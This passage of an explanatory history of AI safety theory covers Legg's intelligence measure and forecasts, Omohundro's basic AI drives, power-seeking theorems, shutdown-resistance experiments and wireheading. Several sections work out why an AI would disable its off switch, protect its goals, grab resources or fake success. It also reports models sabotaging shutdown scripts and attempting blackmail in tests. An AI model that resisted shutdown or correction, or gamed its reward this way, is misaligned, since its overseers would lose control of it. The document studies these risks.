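B has the better plain average, 0.7 against 0.5, but A counts as more intelligent because the simple environment has four times the weight.

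Legg and Hutter checked that the measure ranks simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue scores very low because it is superb at chess but useless in every other environment. A crude program that only remembers which action was best rewarded after each observation scores higher, and a program that plans further ahead scores higher still. In one of their test environments, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward each turn, or climb for no reward and collect a larger one on the way down. An agent that looks only one turn ahead mostly rests, while one that looks two turns ahead climbs and earns over five times as much reward. AIXI gets the highest possible score.

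The measure is a definition, not a practical test, because nobody can compute $K$ exactly. Some researchers told Legg and Hutter that it was obviously wrong, while others said everybody already knew it. One critic left a conference without explaining his objection, and one of the two authors chased him down the street to ask what it was.

The weighting is the most doubtful part. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls the measure a conscientious effort but rejects its appeal to Occam's razor. Complexity also depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter replied that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for any reasonable language. But a few bits matter a lot when programs are short. If another language made the first environment 5 bits long and the second 3, A would score about 0.041 and B about 0.128, reversing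 their ranking.

### Why the measure leaves human values out

The Legg–Hutter measure sums an agent's performance across many environments, each of which sets its own goal. Some reward the agent for curing people and others reward it for making them ill. A program for either type can be turned into the other with only a few extra bits, so the measure doesn't generally give more weight to environments that reward curing people. An agent needs to do well in both types to get a very high score, and being good to people raises its score only in environments that reward it.

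Anyone who thinks of intelligence this way can easily imagine a brilliant machine with a terrible or pointless goal. Nick Bostrom later gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.

A definition cannot show what real machines will be like, though. A philosopher who believes that great intelligence brings moral insight could object that Legg and Hutter left that insight out. They answered similar complaints about consciousness and understanding by saying that these mattered to them only if they affected an agent's performance. The same answer works here, because a machine that can achieve almost any goal is dangerous if it has a bad one, whether or not philosophers call it intelligent. But the measure gives no reason to expect bad goals. Engineers might train a machine so thoroughly on human examples that its goals end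 up fairly human.

Legg and Hutter also noted that an agent with full control of its reward could simply give itself the maximum all the time, much as people take drugs. They suggested that a more accurate theory would have a separate goal system that judges the state of the world, but they left the reward in the environment for simplicity.

### From a failed proof to the "Halloween Scenario"

Legg's early comments on safety were sceptical. Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to develop "Friendly AI", AI whose design ensures it stays safe for people however clever it becomes. In about 2006 Legg sketched a proof on his blog that nobody could prove a powerful AI friendly. The blogger Artir (2016), in *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research*, recalls that the sketch turned out to be unsound. One of Artir's readers understood Legg to be arguing that proving an AI "powerful and safe" would require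 proving it powerful, which Kurt Gödel's results rule out. The reader pointed out that a mathematician could instead assume the AI is powerful and prove only that it is safe.

Legg's thesis has a related result that does hold, about programs that predict sequences of bits. For any such program, a slightly longer one can run it and output the opposite of each prediction, producing a sequence that the predictor gets entirely wrong. So a program that can learn to predict every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex. Legg also showed that, beyond a certain level of complexity, mathematicians cannot prove that any particular program is such a predictor.

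Artir inferred that the first superintelligence would probably come from tinkering rather than careful design. Large language models did come mostly from experiment, but not because of Legg's theorem, since a useful machine doesn't need to predict every possible sequence.

The last chapter of Legg's thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), discusses what superintelligent machines would mean for people. He wrote that the subject was "almost taboo" among researchers, who thought it belonged in science fiction. He argued that nobody could rule out superintelligence, and that its consequences would be so large that even a small probability justified preparing for it.

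Legg compared brains with computers to argue that machines could surpass people. A brain runs on 25 watts, while a large supercomputer of the time used 10 megawatts, or 400,000 times as much. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 75 metres per second, and he gave the speed in a chip's wires as 300 million metres per second. That is the speed of light, which signals on a chip don't reach, but even one-hundredth of it would be 40,000 times as fast as a nerve. These figures make it hard to believe that the brain is the best possible thinking machine, though Legg acknowledged that they don't show people can build a better one.

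Legg then considered three ways people might build an intelligent machine: scaling down AIXI, simulating the brain, and evolving programs using his own measure of intelligence as the test of fitness. He could not say whether any of them would work. He pointed out that to simulate a brain, engineers would need to copy its parts and connections correctly, but not to understand how thought arises from them. If so, people could end up with an intelligent machine they did not understand, which is more or less what happened with large neural networks.

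Legg quoted I. J. Good on the intelligence explosion and wrote that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power. He thought power was neither good nor evil but "amplifies intention". The phrase leaves open whether the danger lies in the intentions of the machine or of the people who own it. Legg did not explain how a machine might come to have bad goals, so this part of his case is less developed than his argument that superintelligence is possible.

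Legg's argument for studying the ethics of intelligent machines early is stronger. Societies usually work out the ethics of a technology after it has caused trouble, and even racial and sexual equality took centuries of debate. If people waited until intelligent machines seemed imminent, he wrote, it would be too late to think the issues through. He called Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute perhaps the leading organisation on the subject, but noted that none of Yudkowsky's writings had appeared in mainstream peer-reviewed journals. The institute gave Legg a prize of 10,000 Canadian dollars for his work.

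Legg dated the danger to the early 2020s in a talk to about 50 people in London on 31 October 2009. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes his last slide. Legg assumed that by that time desktop computers would do a quadrillion operations per second, researchers would have powerful algorithms based on neural networks, and neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would then be building brain-like AGI with "no practical theory of Friendly AI", and the most promising groups would get access to supercomputers a thousand times faster than the desktops.

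Wood could think of two responses. One was to move researchers from AGI to Friendly AI, which would be hard because they worked independently all over the world. The other was to hope that AGI would take longer, which he considered reckless. One of his readers was less worried, arguing that intelligent people are normally good and that a superintelligent machine would probably see humans as its "stupid parents". But intelligent people have similar bodies, brains and upbringings to the people they are good to. The Legg–Hutter measure shows why we can't assume that intelligent machines would also be good.

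### What he told Kruel in 2011

Legg gave his fullest account of the risk in 2011, when he answered Alexander Kruel's questions. He estimated a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no catastrophe interrupted progress.

Kruel also asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction. Legg thought extinction would probably happen eventually, with technology playing a part. He put the chance of extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%," and didn't think anyone had a good estimate. He thought prolonged suffering was unlikely, because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do it efficiently.

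People often repeat these numbers without Kruel's condition that the AI is badly made. If human-level AI has a 90% chance of arriving by 2050 and people have an even chance of making it badly, Legg's range gives a 2% to 23% chance of extinction. The even chance is only an illustration. Legg's ranking also depends on his timetable, because someone who thought human-level AI was centuries away could accept "maybe 50%" and still worry more about something else this century. Legg put an engineered disease a close second to AI, though he admitted that he knew little about engineered diseases.

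Legg thought the developers of a human-level machine, rather than the machine itself, would probably scale it up first, because they would understand how it worked. The machine would then start to improve itself. That might go very fast, or it might stall because extra computing power brought smaller and smaller gains. Legg did not settle which would happen, and this is the gap in Good's argument.

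Legg doubted that anyone could design safety measures before designing the AGI itself. He called it "a bit of a chicken and egg issue", because researchers did not agree on what intelligence was, let alone how a human-level machine would work. Theorists could usefully settle some questions in advance, but he thought an abstract analysis would be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of AGI.

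Later events partly support him. In 2017 Legg and colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people about 900 times which of two short video clips looked better. Developers later used this kind of feedback to make chatbots more helpful and less harmful, and they could hardly have worked out the details before they had programs to try it on. But Legg's approach is much safer for weak machines than for strong ones, because people who learn how to control a machine only by building it need the first dangerous one to fail in a way they can survive and correct.

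Legg thought the field needed much more money for safety, but he thought the main obstacle was cultural and expected it to shrink as AI improved. He also feared that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, companies and governments might "start to secretly panic" and begin an arms race.

### DeepMind and its ethics board

By then Legg was helping to run a company that was trying to build AGI. He had met Demis Hassabis in 2009, when both were researchers at University College London, and in 2010 they founded DeepMind with Hassabis's childhood friend Mustafa Suleyman. Legg's doubts about abstract safety work suggest why he may have been willing to build something he thought might kill everyone. He may have believed that somebody has to understand AGI before anybody can make it safe, though that reasoning would also justify every competitor in trying to build it.

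Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, for a reported £400 million. According to press reports, the founders insisted on an ethics board to oversee how Google used the technology, and ruled out military uses. These conditions were unusual for the sale of a small company, and they are good evidence that the founders meant what they said about risk. But the board proved a weak safeguard. For years neither company would name its members, so outsiders could not tell whether it had ever stopped anything. DeepMind tried to negotiate more independence, but Google ended the talks in 2021. Google adopted a general rule against AI weapons in 2018 and dropped it in February 2025.

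DeepMind may also have contributed to the race that Legg feared. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they did not want Google to control the most powerful AI. Legg's Dwarkesh Podcast episode, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, covered whether DeepMind had sped up AI's capabilities more than its safety. Nobody can answer that with confidence, because it depends on what the same researchers would have done elsewhere.

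At DeepMind, Legg led the technical team working on AGI safety. He also raised the subject, which many people found absurd, in job interviews to see how applicants coped with it. Lila Ibrahim, the company's chief operating officer, told TIME that her conversations with him made her worry about her children's future. Legg said that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in the field, used to think he was "pretty crazy" to expect human-level AI by 2028. In 2023, both changed their forecasts to between five and twenty years.

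By 2023 Legg had become more hopeful about safety. He gave a 70% chance that researchers would know by 2028 how to make powerful AI behave as intended. If this were independent of his 50% chance of AGI by the same year, there would be a 15% chance of AGI by 2028 without a solution. He argued that pessimists had failed to notice progress on old problems, such as getting machines to understand human values. Language models understand them quite well. But by Legg's own definition of intelligence, understanding what people want makes a machine better at achieving its goals, whatever they are.

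### How his forecasts have held up

Legg made his most specific prediction in a blog post on the last day of 2011. He expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, almost all of them learned, and would solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

By the end of 2019, separate programs could do each of these things, but no single system could do them all. DeepMind's Gato came close in May 2022. Its single neural network could play video games, describe pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm, but it could not process sound. Legg's prediction was therefore about two and a half years too early, or a little more if the system also had to process sound. This was still an impressive prediction for 2011, when most AI researchers worked on narrow programs.

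The Halloween forecast was also good on technology. Graphics cards for desktop computers reached a quadrillion operations per second, at least in the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use, in about 2022. The first supercomputer a thousand times faster went into service the same year. Neural networks did produce the powerful algorithms, although the leading designs owed little to new discoveries about the brain. Legg was right that there would be no practical theory of Friendly AI. The sudden leap to superintelligence that he feared did not happen in the early 2020s.

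His date for AGI has hardly moved in about 25 years. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes a December 2025 interview in which he defined minimal AGI as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI would cover everything human minds can do, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies, and he expected it three to six years after minimal AGI. If he meant full AGI in 2011, his forecast would now be the early 2030s.

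Legg was also less stubborn than he seems in keeping the same number. In his 2011 blog post he described his forecast as a log-normal curve, which rises quickly and tails off slowly, with a mean of 2028 and a peak at 2025. If AGI had not arrived by September 2026, that curve, counted from 2011, would leave only about a 30% chance of its arriving by the end of 2028. Legg still said 50% that month, so he must have found recent progress encouraging. The curve also implies a 90% chance by about 2037, but he had told Kruel 2050, so his dates were never as precise as the curve suggests.

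He made the September statement in a *Financial Times* interview, which 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026) summarises in Chinese. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just announced that AGI was here, citing OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. Legg did not think Astra met even OpenAI's definition of AGI, a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive work.

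The same week, Legg, Hassabis and James Manyika of Google launched the DeepMind Institute. Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, describes it as a forum where researchers from inside and outside the company would tackle the biggest questions about AGI. The institute introduced itself by arguing that people "urgently need interdisciplinary thinking" as AGI approaches. Legg had written much the same in his thesis 18 years earlier, when he described such thinking as preparing in advance.

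In one of the institute's first essays, the DeepMind researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan warned that Astra's reasoning was becoming harder for people to read and that competition gave companies less reason to fix this. Legg told the *Financial Times* that AI was improving "very, very fast" and that the industry could not let capabilities get ahead of safety. Dario Amodei, the head of DeepMind's rival Anthropic, had proposed releasing the most advanced models more slowly without stopping research. Legg thought the idea was worth considering but said companies still had to work out how to do it.

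## What did Steve Omohundro's argument about AI drives show?

Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal, even a harmless one, gives a capable machine reasons to stay switched on, protect its goal and gather resources. Shane Legg had left open how a machine might come to have bad goals, but if Omohundro was right, a machine can be dangerous even without them.

Omohundro earned a doctorate in physics at Berkeley. From 1986 to 1988 he taught computer science at the University of Illinois, where he helped Stephen Wolfram create the mathematics program Mathematica. At Thinking Machines, Danny Hillis's supercomputer company, he and Cliff Lasser developed the first programming language for the company's main product. He later published on machine learning and computer vision. He then founded Self-Aware Systems in Palo Alto to build software that understands and improves itself, the same kind of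 system he was warning about.

Omohundro presented "The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence" to about 1,000 people at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in September 2007. A shorter paper, *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008), followed at the first conference on AGI, in Memphis in March 2008. In the abstract, he defined drives as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

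### Why a self-improving machine would maximise utility

Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, argued that a machine that keeps rewriting itself would become more predictable, because self-improvement pushes every design towards maximising expected utility. A machine that doesn't maximise expected utility has what he called vulnerabilities, which waste its resources.

His simplest example is a circular preference. An agent prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. If each trip between cities costs $5 and the agent has $300, it will drive round the loop 20 times and end up where it started, with no money.

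Inconsistent beliefs can be just as expensive. Suppose a machine thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of no rain. It should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells it both collects $1.20 and pays out $1, whatever the weather. According to a theorem that economists developed from the 1940s onwards, an agent that can't be exploited in these ways must act as if it were maximising expected utility.

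Evolution removes only the vulnerabilities that harm animals in practice. Omohundro remembered a male bird that mistook its reflection in his family's car bumper for a rival and attacked it every day for a month. Birds did not evolve around shiny bumpers, so evolution had not removed this vulnerability. A self-improving machine could look for such vulnerabilities in itself before anything exploited them.

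Designers may push machines in the same direction. In *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, Omohundro (2013) asked readers to imagine designing Israel's Iron Dome missile defence, where a mistake could kill many people. Anyone in that position would optimise the system as much as possible.

The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that gives 1 to exactly that behaviour and 0 to everything else. A robot that always lets its owner switch it off can therefore be consistent. To conclude that a consistent machine would be dangerous, Omohundro also had to assume that its goal concerned the state of the world, such as the number of chess games won.

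His argument also assumed that machines could improve themselves greatly, which many AI researchers doubted. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, noted that attempts to build a program that learns and improves indefinitely had failed for half a century. Sceptics called the idea the "bootstrap fallacy". But most of the drives don't depend on self-improvement, since a machine needs only a goal and some foresight to predict that being switched off would interfere with that goal.

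### How the drives follow from a goal

Omohundro's main example was a robot whose utility function counts the chess games it wins.

A game-playing robot has a reason to improve itself because it makes an improvement once and benefits from it in every later game. Suppose it has time for 10,000 more games and wins half of them. If it gives up 50 games to rewrite its search routine and then wins 52% of the rest, it loses 25 wins from the games it skipped and gains 199 in the games it plays. In his Memphis talk, Omohundro (2009, *AGI-08 Talk*) said that trying to prevent such self-improvement was hopeless. If engineers blocked the robot's access to its own code, it would look for a way around the block. If they gave it a revulsion against changing its code, it might build a second program to do the work.

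The robot also has a reason to protect its utility function. Suppose its owner wants to change that function so that the robot spends half its time on checkers. The robot judges the change by its present function, which counts only chess wins, and expects half as many of them. It will therefore resist, for much the same reason that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine keeps its original goal.

There are exceptions. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) suggested that a very poor machine might take a marketer's money to promote his products, and that a defeated military system would accept new goals if the alternative was destruction. He thought such cases were rare, but the second could be common, because owners can often threaten to scrap a machine. The chess robot, for example, should agree to play checkers if it believes its owner will otherwise scrap it.

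Self-improvement and goal protection can also conflict, because a more capable successor with slightly different goals is a danger to the machine that builds it. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, an economics paper, describes an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It may refrain from developing more powerful abilities because it would face the same control problem that people face with AI. This is somewhat reassuring, but the AI would no longer have this reason to hold back once it solved the control problem.

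Finally, nearly every goal takes space, time, matter and energy. More computers would help the chess robot search for moves, and money would buy it chess books and tutors. If nothing in its utility function counts against crime, it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. Omohundro joked that "the damn thing wants to build a spaceship", because most of the energy and matter are in space.

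How far the robot would go to get more resources depends on how much they help. Suppose it expects 1,000 wins with its present computer and 1,010 with a stolen one, but the theft carries a 5% chance that the police will shut it down and leave it with only 100. The risk lowers its expected total by about 45 wins and the computer adds 10, so the robot should not steal the computer. The drive is much stronger if the function also counts wins by copies of the robot, since each stolen computer could then run another player.

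### The chess robot and the off switch

Roboticists often told nervous visitors that they could always unplug a robot. Omohundro's reply is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the robot expects to win 100 more games if its owner switches it off tonight and 1,000 if it stays on. It can try to disable the switch, with a 90% chance of success, but the attempt uses up time in which it would have won 5 games. If it tries, it can expect

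$$0.9 \times 1{,}000 + 0.1 \times 100 - 5 = 905 \text{ wins}$$

If the robot does nothing, it gets 100. Trying to stay on uses up 5 and adds 900 if it succeeds, so trying is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 5/900, or about 0.6%. The robot resists because it can't win games while it is off, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct.

This result depends on three assumptions. First, the robot must have a long-term goal. If it cares only about tonight's games, it gets 100 wins if it leaves the switch alone and 95 if it tampers with it. Second, the robot must have a model of the switch and what it does. Deep Blue had no such model, so it could not consider stopping IBM's engineers from turning it off. Third, the utility function must place no value on obeying the owner. If the designers subtract 1,000 for any attempt to tamper with the switch, trying is worth −95 and the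 robot leaves the switch alone.

The example also assumes that the robot loses almost nothing if its attempt fails. Suppose the owner scraps the robot at once if he catches it. With a 90% chance of success, trying is still worth 895 wins. With a 5% chance, it is worth only 45, so the robot does better to let him switch it off and take its 100. A weak robot and a strong one with the same goal would therefore behave differently, so good behaviour by weak machines is poor evidence of how strong ones will behave.

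Omohundro went further and wrote that if the owner kept trying to unplug it, the robot would "become a killer", since its utility function gives no negative weight to murder. This is harder to establish than the claim that the robot would resist, because murder would have to work better than alternatives such as copying itself to another computer or persuading the owner that it is worth keeping. Killing its owner would also give everyone else a reason to destroy the robot. A press release for a later version of the paper, Cision's *Chess robots to cause Judgment Day?*, did not dwell on such details and compared the danger to the plot of a *Terminator* film.

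### Could programmers just leave the drives out?

Omohundro had expected people to hear his argument and start designing safer systems. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalled that people in his early audiences instead stood up, red in the face, and shouted things like "economics doesn't describe intelligence". Others told him that he was treating machines as human, or that the drives applied only to systems that had evolved or had emotions. This is his own account, and he probably remembered the angriest people best. He got more useful comments at the Memphis conference, and he credited them, especially Carl Shulman's, with several additions to the paper. Shulman had pointed out that a machine might deliberately add a preference for revenge to its utility function to deter attackers.

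The robot's calculation contains no pride, fear or ambition, so Omohundro cannot fairly be accused of treating machines as human, as critics had accused Kevin Warwick of doing. The complaint about economics is stronger, because people are intelligent yet often fail to maximise expected utility. Omohundro knew this and thought the theory would describe AI better than it described people.

The philosopher Colin Allen and the ethicist Wendell Wallach criticised that assumption in their reply to his chapter in the 2012 collection by Eden and colleagues. They wrote that economists had moved on from the selfish utility-maximiser, and that even bacteria cooperate. Animals often get by on simple rules of thumb that suit their surroundings. They argued that if Omohundro considered these "as rational as possible", his theory ruled nothing out. They also accused him of assuming that a machine will do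 something merely because it can. That is unfair, since he spent most of his effort explaining why it would have a reason to. But they were right that he had not shown that real machines would resemble his ideal agent closely enough for his argument to apply.

The drives follow from the goal without programmers adding them, which answers the more common objection that programmers could simply leave them out. Programmers can add other goals that outweigh the drives, and Omohundro agreed that they should, but he thought it would be hard to do by listing bad behaviour. In the 2012 chapter, he imagined designers who try to stop the robot from robbing people at cash machines by giving it an aversion to being within 10 feet of one. Money still serves the robot's goal, so it robs people just outside that distance. If the designers forbid it to take things by force, it might hire someone else to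 do so.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from a research group in Utrecht, summarised Omohundro's view as the claim that a machine's goals always justify the means. That is true of a robot whose utility function covers only chess. It is less clearly true of the language models that companies later built, which learn a broad sense of acceptable behaviour from human writing and feedback rather than from a list of bans. Such a model is much less likely to think that a gap in the rules makes it fine to rob someone from 11 feet away. Experiments are needed to find out whether it will still behave well when its task gives it a strong incentive to behave badly.

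### What the theorems prove

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom turned Omohundro's idea into the "instrumental convergence thesis", which holds that agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. Mathematicians then tried to prove versions of it.

In 2016 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares modeled a universe divided into regions, each with its own resources. They showed that an agent that doesn't care what happens in a region will usually do best to take its resources and use them elsewhere, even if people live in that region. Omohundro called their model "a great start".

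The best-known theorems come from "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power", which Alex Turner and colleagues published in 2021. The basic idea is to count how many goals favor each choice. Suppose an agent can be switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If its utility function assigns the ten outcomes random numbers from the same range, there is a 9 in 10 chance that the best outcome requires staying on. If staying on offers 99 outcomes instead of nine, the chance is 99%. Turner and colleagues proved similar results for a wide class of environments. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended them to agents that make imperfect decisions, as long as the same decision-making method can serve many different goals.

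These theorems make part of Omohundro's argument precise, but they are about most possible goals, and engineers do not choose goals at random. They train a machine on particular tasks and throw away versions that behave badly. The 2021 theorems also describe agents that choose perfectly, and Turner himself later warned against treating them as evidence about trained systems.

Several philosophers have argued that even the idealised case is weaker than people think. J. Dmitri Gallow asked in 2024 what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were picked at random. He found a bias towards keeping those desires and towards choices that leave more options open later, but not towards everything on Bostrom's list, and he thought these biases gave at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe. David Thorstad argued the same year that the theorems don't show that machines would seek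 power on a scale that threatens humanity, since an agent that prefers to keep its options open may be satisfied with very few of them.

Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argued in 2025 that rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, but not to keep those goals. If the chess robot stops caring about chess at eight o'clock, it doesn't fail at anything afterwards, because it no longer has the goal. This is a good objection to the claim that every rational agent must protect its goals. It seems less effective against Omohundro's robot, which at seven o'clock is already adding up the games it expects to win after eight. Losing the goal would lower that total, so the robot has a reason to prevent the change.

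### What happened when researchers tried to switch models off

In 2025 and 2026 researchers could test the argument on language models that write and run their own commands. The research group Palisade gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Several leading models sometimes rewrote or disabled the shutdown program, and a few did so even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Others never interfered. In a separate test by Anthropic, models from several companies worked for a fictional firm and learned that an executive planned to replace them, and many tried to blackmail him.

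Researchers disagree about what this means. A team at Google DeepMind suspected that the models in Palisade's test were confused about whether the instruction to finish the problems or the one to allow the shutdown mattered more. When the team stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, the models it tested stopped resisting. Palisade replied that clearer wording did not stop every model, and that models resisted more when told they would never run again. Critics of both experiments point out that the situations were artificial, and that a model may be acting out a familiar story about a computer that refuses to be shut down.

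The results do not show that the models want to live, but Omohundro's argument does not require that. A model that disables a shutdown program to finish its maths behaves like the chess robot, though it may not have reasoned like it. Training rewards models for completing tasks and getting past obstacles, so a model could pick up the habit of removing whatever is in its way without working out what would happen if it were off. The difference matters for safety because better training might break a habit, while a machine that reasoned about being switched off would look for a way round each new rule. In either case, clearer instructions are only a partial remedy, since people who need to stop a machine quickly may not have worded its instructions perfectly beforehand.

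### Omohundro's remedy: mathematical proof

Omohundro did not want work on such systems to stop. In 2007 he compared their designers to the framers of the American constitution, who first decided what rights they wanted and then invented a balance of powers to protect them. He wanted people outside technology to help choose the systems' values. In 2016 he wrote that he had seen no evidence that giving machines good goals was "extremely hard", though simple proposals tended to bring back the same problems in a more complicated form.

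In the 2012 chapter, he set out a detailed plan called "Safe-AI Scaffolding". Builders of stone arches use a temporary frame to hold the stones until the arch can support itself. Similarly, engineers would first build intelligent systems with strict limits, such as a fixed computer, running time and energy budget. They would prove mathematically that the chance of a system breaking its limits was below some small number, which could not be zero because a cosmic ray might flip a bit in the computer's memory. If anything unexpected happened, the system would switch itself off. Engineers would then use these systems to help design more powerful ones.

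Omohundro saw that safeguards proven to work might still fail to contain a machine that wanted to escape, because the machine could look for differences between the real hardware and its mathematical description. He therefore wanted machines that valued their limits, with the proven safeguards as a second line of defence.

Omohundro has since put even more weight on proof. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), he and Tegmark called it the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI. They argued that even a superintelligent machine cannot do what is provably impossible, and that simple, reliable hardware can easily check a proof, however intelligent the machine that wrote it. Ben Goertzel had doubted that such guarantees were feasible. In a passage quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he pointed out that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise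 their theories.

A more ordinary difficulty is that engineers have to define safety before they can prove that a system is safe. Nobody knows how to state precisely that a system must not manipulate its owner, although engineers can do so for other requirements, such as not leaking a secret key.

Omohundro now runs Beneficial AI Research and was still giving talks on provable safety in 2026. In *Regulating AGI*, he argues that liability laws will fail against an AGI that can hide where it came from, and proposes mathematically provable contracts instead. He had long expected AI to make proofs easy to produce, and it has become very good at writing them. In an online discussion, he wrote that he would start with the hardware, because provably secure chips would let people limit how much computing an AI gets and whether it can copy itself. Such chips could reduce the chess robot's chance of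 disabling its switch from 90% to below 0.6%, where trying is no longer worthwhile, but they would not stop the robot from persuading its owner not to press the switch.

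## What safety problems did universal AI theorists work out mathematically?

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, called Steve Omohundro's paper on AI drives "closely reasoned but non-mathematical". In 2011 and 2012, Hibbard and a few others studied similar questions using the equations that Marcus Hutter had written for AIXI, his ideal reward-seeking agent. They argued that a capable agent will often find it easier to fake success than to do its task, and that several natural ways of defining a goal would allow this. Hibbard had learned from criticism of his own earlier proposal how hard it is to define a goal.

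### A machine that wants people to be happy

In 2001 Hibbard, who usually wrote about computer graphics, devoted a magazine column to AI, partly in reply to Bill Joy. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) agreed with Joy that people would not accept a ban on intelligent machines, because "wealth without work" was too tempting. He thought they would accept a regulation requiring such machines to love all humans. He expected the machines within about 100 years. The column summarised the draft of a book that came out in 2002.

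Hibbard proposed that engineers first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then wire what these machines had learned into more powerful ones, which would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement when they were not. He preferred this to controlling machines with laws like the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's, because laws are ambiguous and he could imagine a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes" in them.

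He himself saw that a machine that maximised average happiness might let unhappy people die, since their deaths would raise the average. He wanted machines to value each person separately, as a mother values each of her children, and to have no self-interested values.

Eliezer Yudkowsky saw another problem with Hibbard's machine. In a May 2003 message, which Hibbard quoted in a mailing list reply, Yudkowsky wrote that a drug could satisfy the machine, and so could "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy faces. The machine would appear to work until it was strong enough to replace people with mannequins. In a later book chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether the galaxy would end up "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces".

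In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued that this machine would have to be clever enough to take over the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. He also thought that anyone able to build a superintelligence could build a recogniser that smileys would not fool.

His first answer confuses the machine's planner with its recogniser. The planner could distinguish a mannequin from a person, but the reward comes from the recogniser. If the recogniser gives a mannequin the highest score, correcting it would not increase the reward. The second answer is better, but the recogniser would have to withstand a superintelligence that searches for ways to fool it. Since 2013, researchers have found that changing a picture too slightly for people to notice can make a good image recogniser mistake one object for another.

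Hibbard gave up the proposal, though he never accepted the smiley-face objection. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) wrote that the machine would maximise its reinforcement by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. He credited Hutter and the AI theorist Daniel Dewey with describing the general problem. Yudkowsky had made much the same point nine years earlier in his remark about the drug. A perfect recogniser would not help, because the drugged people really would be smiling.

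### The delusion box

A machine might also leave people alone and interfere with its own senses. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their brains' pleasure centres instead of eating.

Mark Ring, of Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory IDSIA, and Laurent Orseau, of a French agricultural research institute, gave the idea a mathematical form in 2011. Their paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, places an imaginary "delusion box" between an agent and the world. At each step the agent takes an ordinary action and also sends the box a short program. The box runs the program on whatever the world sends back, and the agent observes only the result. At first the box changes nothing, but the agent can program it to show anything. A robot that can reach its own camera could alter what it sees in a similar way.

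They compared four agents. All four learn about the world as AIXI does and choose the action with the highest expected utility, but each has a different utility function:

- The reinforcement-learning agent's utility is the reward it observes, a number from 0 to 1.
- The goal-seeking agent gets 1 when its observations show that it has reached a set goal, and each step of delay halves the value.
- The prediction-seeking agent gets 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation.
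- The knowledge-seeking agent gains utility by ruling out as many descriptions of the world as it can.

The reward agent simply programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let $P$ be the probability, in the agent's estimate, that the box exists, and $\bar r$ the average reward for honest work. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Honest work is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if it would earn the maximum in a world without a box. So the agent uses the box at the latest when

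$$P > P\bar r + (1 - P), \quad \text{that is,} \quad P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If honest work brings an average reward of 0.6, the agent cheats once it is about 71% sure that the box exists. If the average is 0.99, it cheats once it is about 99% sure. Raising the reward for honest work therefore only delays the cheating, because a good learner can become arbitrarily close to certain that the box exists.

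The goal-seeking agent needs even less confidence. Suppose its goal is to see a parcel on a doorstep, which takes 10 steps to achieve and 3 to fake. Faking becomes the better choice once $P$ exceeds $2^{3-10}$, or about 0.8%.

The prediction-seeking agent uses the box to make its observations easy to predict. An agent can expect to make up to about 1,000 wrong predictions while learning a world described by a 1,000-bit program. If it instead programs the box to show only zeros, it can predict every observation from then on.

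Only the knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to leave the box alone, because it learns nothing from observations it has written itself. Ring and Orseau concluded that such an agent might be the best basis for AGI. They meant that it would do what its designers had specified. That would not make it safe, because it might experiment on people, as Schmidhuber's curious machines might.

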